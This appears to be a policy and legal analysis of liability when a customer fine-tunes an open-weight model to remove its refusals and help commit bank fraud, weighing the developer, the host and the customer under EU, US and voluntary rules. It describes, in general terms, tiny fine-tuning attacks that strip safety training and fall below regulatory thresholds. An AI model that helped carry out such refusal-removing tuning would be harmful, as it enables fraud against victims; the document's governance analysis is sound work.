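| Ground | Open-weight developer | Host | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to prevent the fraud | Could harden the model before release | Could harden the model, screen the file, test the result or refuse to release it | Could choose not to commit it |
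| Knowledge | Knows that tuning can remove refusals, but never sees the job | Can read the file and question the tuned model | Knows the purpose |
| Causing the change | Published a model that anyone can change | Ran the training | Chose the data and ordered the run |
| Profit | Usually nothing from this job | The fee | The stolen money |

On all four grounds, the host is closer to this fraud than the developer is. A different crime could change the order. Filtering pretraining data does little to prevent fraud, but if the customer had wanted help with a biological weapon, the developer would matter more because only it could have filtered that data.

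How much each ground should count depends on the reason for holding someone responsible. A court punishing a crime cares most about intention, and only the customer intended the crime. A regulator who wants to prevent the next fraud will look for whoever can stop it most easily. Victims who want their money back need someone who can pay, and the customer may have disappeared.

Basing a tuning service's liability on knowledge is awkward because a host can decide how much to know. If the law punished only hosts that had noticed a harmful file, hosts could protect themselves by never opening customers' files. A standard based on what a careful host would have noticed avoids this problem, but it requires deciding how careful a host must be.

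### The case for each answer

One argument for holding the developer responsible is that it chose the pretraining data, did the safety training and decided to publish weights it could never recall. The developer's improvements also reach every host that adopts the new model, while a host's improvements protect only its own service. But hosts can also make released weights safer by hardening and realigning them, and the developer can't see the fine-tuning jobs it would be liable for. A developer facing that liability might stop publishing weights, and honest users would lose a useful model.

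Supporters of host responsibility can point out that only the host has the training file, the model before and after fine-tuning, and the customer's account details. Egler and colleagues' tests of an auditing agent showed that a host's checks are imperfect, so hosts could fairly be required to run a reasonable check, but not to catch every attack. A more serious objection is that a customer turned away by one host can go to another, or tune the model on rented GPUs. Strict duties could then reduce honest customers' privacy somewhat and stop only the less determined criminals.

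Others would say that neither the developer nor the host should answer for a customer's crime. People don't usually blame the seller of a general-purpose tool when a buyer misuses it, and a model that can write letters for a real bank can also write them for a scammer posing as one. This position is most convincing when the company took sensible precautions. It is least convincing when a business accidentally weakens a model's refusals by tuning it on ordinary instructions, because the business has done nothing wrong and the host is in the best position to warn it.

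### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. When an open-weight developer uploads a model to a repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be.

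The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, a category of large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. Its main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The EU's amendments to the Act in July 2026 did not change this threshold because it is in the guidelines rather than the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

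A standard rule of thumb shows how far ordinary tuning is from the threshold:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Take a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer who tunes it on 100 million tokens:

original training = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

threshold = one third of that = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

tuning run = 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

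The threshold is 50,000 times the computation used in the tuning run, so the customer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 800 times what the run used.

An attack can consist of ten 200-token examples repeated five times. That is 10,000 tokens and about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is 500 million times below the main threshold. Gomes (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026) calls this a "regulatory blind spot" because the most dangerous modifications take very little computation.

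The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", so that most companies can build on existing models without a heavy burden. That makes sense for duties that mainly involve documentation, since the amount of computation is a fair guide to how much new data a model was trained on, though not to whether it still refuses harmful requests.

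### What these rules require in the fraud case

Training the 70-billion-weight model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the Act does not presume that it has systemic risk. If the developer releases it under a free and open-source license and makes no money from access to it, the developer is exempt from most documentation duties. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, neither of which helps against tuning attacks. The host has no duties as a provider. Even if the tuning run had crossed the threshold for becoming a provider, the modifier would mainly have had to document its own changes and data. The rules for general-purpose models therefore don't require either company to protect this model's refusals.

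Providers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are open. The European Commission extends these duties to those who make large changes to a model, partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of those changes. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should consider them in its own risk assessment.

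Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reaches a similar conclusion. Below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider, although neither the Act nor the guidelines say so explicitly. The Act also doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed, so an open-weight developer could be responsible for keeping documentation up to date about changes it doesn't know about.

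Orrick notes a possible exception for a company that puts a modified model on the market under its own name, which may make it the provider. This could discourage a host from realigning and renaming a model, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek-R1, because the host might take on legal duties for the safer version that it didn't have for the original.

It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer orders a tuning run and a host carries it out. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor when tuning happens through an online service. By that test, the host looks like the modifier if it keeps the tuned weights, though a customer who downloads them looks more like one. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has since published answers to common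 questions, under which duties can depend on operational control as well as the size of the change.

The guidelines are unclear on whether successive changes to a model count together, so Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. A host could reach the threshold by running 50,000 jobs like the one in the example, but the jobs probably wouldn't count as a single modification because each produces a separate model.

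The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, which include many of the older open models in hosts' catalogs. According to the CADE Project, the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

### EU rules that depend on control

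A new EU ban comes closer to dividing duties between developers and hosts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, prohibits certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material showing identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until December 2, 2026, to comply, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material "without requiring significant technical modification."

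The regulation's listed safeguards include data cleaning and refusal training, which a developer can do before release. They also include classifiers, usage restrictions and abuse detection, which a host can operate. If people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it was open source. An open-weight developer therefore shouldn't have to recall every copy, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can't claim that the model is out of its reach.

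It is unclear whether fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification under the ban. A long and difficult engineering project presumably would, but a tuning run on ten examples, which takes minutes, might not. If a court decided that it didn't, developers would have to consider whether their safeguards against this material survive a short tuning run.

From December 2, 2027, another rule will require companies that provide systems for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, to have written agreements with the suppliers of their models and tools. The agreements must specify what information and technical access the suppliers will give. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that builds a hiring tool on a tuned open model might therefore need agreements with both the host and the original developer,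 even if the developer has never dealt with the company or the host.

None of these rules compensates the fraud victims. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Companies that deploy modified models can be liable under it. In the fraud case, the fraudster deployed the modified model, so the directive may not help the victims much.

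### US state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to disclose safety risks. It applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Training the 70-billion-weight model took about a sixteenth of that number, and the tuning run took less than a two-millionth, so the act probably would not apply to either company in the fraud case.

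Victims could still sue under a state's ordinary negligence law, which requires companies to take reasonable care. In a suit against the host, they would have to show what reasonable care means for a tuning service, perhaps by comparing the host with OpenAI and Microsoft, which screen training files and test tuned models.

### Voluntary schemes

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework that tries to divide the work more fully. Before releasing a model, the developer filters the training data, tests the most dangerous versions that others could make by fine-tuning it, chooses how to release it and publishes documentation. After release, the developer can no longer see who is using the weights, so the platforms that distribute the model and the companies that deploy it are responsible for identity checks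 and monitoring.

For models of intermediate risk, the framework permits only a restricted or staged release, and only if developers and hosting platforms both take protective measures. It doesn't explain how a developer would check on hosts with which it has no contract, and it sets no standard for screening training files or testing tuned models. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes. Z.ai has an interest in the answer because it is an open-weight developer, although it also runs its own service and would have some of a host's duties.

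Tse and colleagues draw on 2024 guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition. The guidance distinguishes between model providers, "adapters" who modify models, hosting services and application developers, each with different ways to reduce risk. In the fraud case, the customer and the host share the adapter's role, because the customer chose the data and the host did the training. A scheme that assigns each role to a different company can miss this overlap.

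Amazon describes safety in Nova Forge as a responsibility it shares with customers. In the supervised fine-tuning guide, AWS makes customers responsible for testing their whole application on realistic data and deciding whether the results are safe enough. Amazon uses a tuning method meant to limit changes to the model's safety, and keeps some controls that customers can't turn off, including protections for children and privacy.

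This arrangement suits honest customers, who know best how they will use the model, but it does little to stop a customer who wants a model that helps with fraud. Amazon also both trained Nova and runs the tuning service, so it can agree on a division of duties with the customer alone. A company that hosts open-weight models also has to account for the developer, which may have no contract with the host or the customer.

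Open-weight developers often use a model card, the document published alongside a model, to describe the safeguards others should add. In its card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that companies may need extra safeguards to match the protections around the models it serves itself, and the card for Inkling recommends filters. This advice is useful to hosts but not binding, because model cards are not enforceable contracts (Klyman, 2024, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*).

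According to Klyman, China's 2023 rules require companies that provide generative AI services to act against people who use those services to break the law, for example by warning them, limiting what they can do or suspending their access. A host that serves a fine-tuned model to the public in China would presumably have to do this whether or not it trained the model.

### Licenses and use policies

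A developer can prohibit certain uses of its model in a license or an acceptable use policy. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had published the weights of their main models, and found 127 different restrictions. Twenty-six of the policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only seven explicitly prohibited content about weapons. A host that offers models from many developers could therefore have to enforce a different list of restrictions for each developer. Developers also rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

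Chae and colleagues found a use policy for only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, while 61.4% had permissive licenses, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use and modify the model for almost any purpose. If a developer adds a separate use policy to such a license, the two conflict, and the license may well prevail.

US courts are also often reluctant to enforce use policies that appear only behind a link and that the user never accepted. Open-source licenses are copyright licenses, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. Even when the terms are valid, the developer usually can't see who is breaking them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a prohibition in the license. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when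 people upload modified versions of a model.

A host can more easily enforce the same restrictions, because its customers accept its terms when they open an account and it can suspend those who break them. The developer's policy would therefore be more effective if the host included it in its own terms. Klyman notes that developers' contracts with distributors such as Together AI often include use restrictions, but it is unclear how closely those restrictions match the developers' own policies.

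Orrick suggests that developers put stronger terms in their contracts with companies that modify their models. The terms could require these companies to report changes, allow audits, accept limits on tuning and cover any fines their breaches cause. This is practical when a developer licenses a model to a few known hosts, but such terms are difficult to include in an open license because the EU's open-source exemption requires that people be free to use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission allows reasonable safety restrictions on especially risky uses but hasn't defined exactly which terms are acceptable. A developer that tries too hard to pass duties on to hosts could lose the exemption and take on more duties itself.

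Chae and colleagues propose standard use policies, licenses specific to open-weight models, and a "safety card" for each model. The card would record which other models had influenced the model, how the developer had aligned it and how it behaved in safety tests. A host could use the card to choose models for its catalog and to check whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe, but the card would not restrain a host that ignored it.

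### Where new duties could fall

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways governments could handle the risks from modified models: regulate the original developers, regulate those who modify the models, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. The researchers expect that rules for original developers will need to cover modification, for example by requiring safeguards or limits on what customers can change. They also recommend voluntary guidance for both groups, and targeted rules for modifiers if some of them could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

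A closed-model vendor could enforce limits on how customers modify its model, but an open-weight developer gives up that power when it publishes the weights. Rules for that developer would have to cover its work before release or prohibit the release.

Williams and colleagues worry that rules for modifiers would be hard to apply because there are so many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations. Regulating hosts would avoid part of this problem, because one host may run fine-tuning jobs for thousands of customers and can use the same tests on every job. Another concern is that modifiers may not have enough access to the original model to judge the risks. This is less of a problem for hosts of open models because they have the full weights.

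Gomes would build some controls into the chips, which could keep verifiable records of training runs and limit the computation available to unverified runs. The records might help investigators after a crime. Like the EU's threshold, a limit on computation would miss small tuning attacks because they use so little of it.

A reasonable rule could require hosts to screen training files, test tuned models before releasing them, and act on reports of misuse. A host that did this competently would not be liable for an attack that got through. In the fraud case, a host that had skipped these checks would share responsibility with the customer. The developer would be responsible for its own work before releasing the weights, including any false claims about what it had filtered or tested.

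Small hosts would need affordable tools to comply, and the rule would probably do more about accidental damage than about determined criminals.
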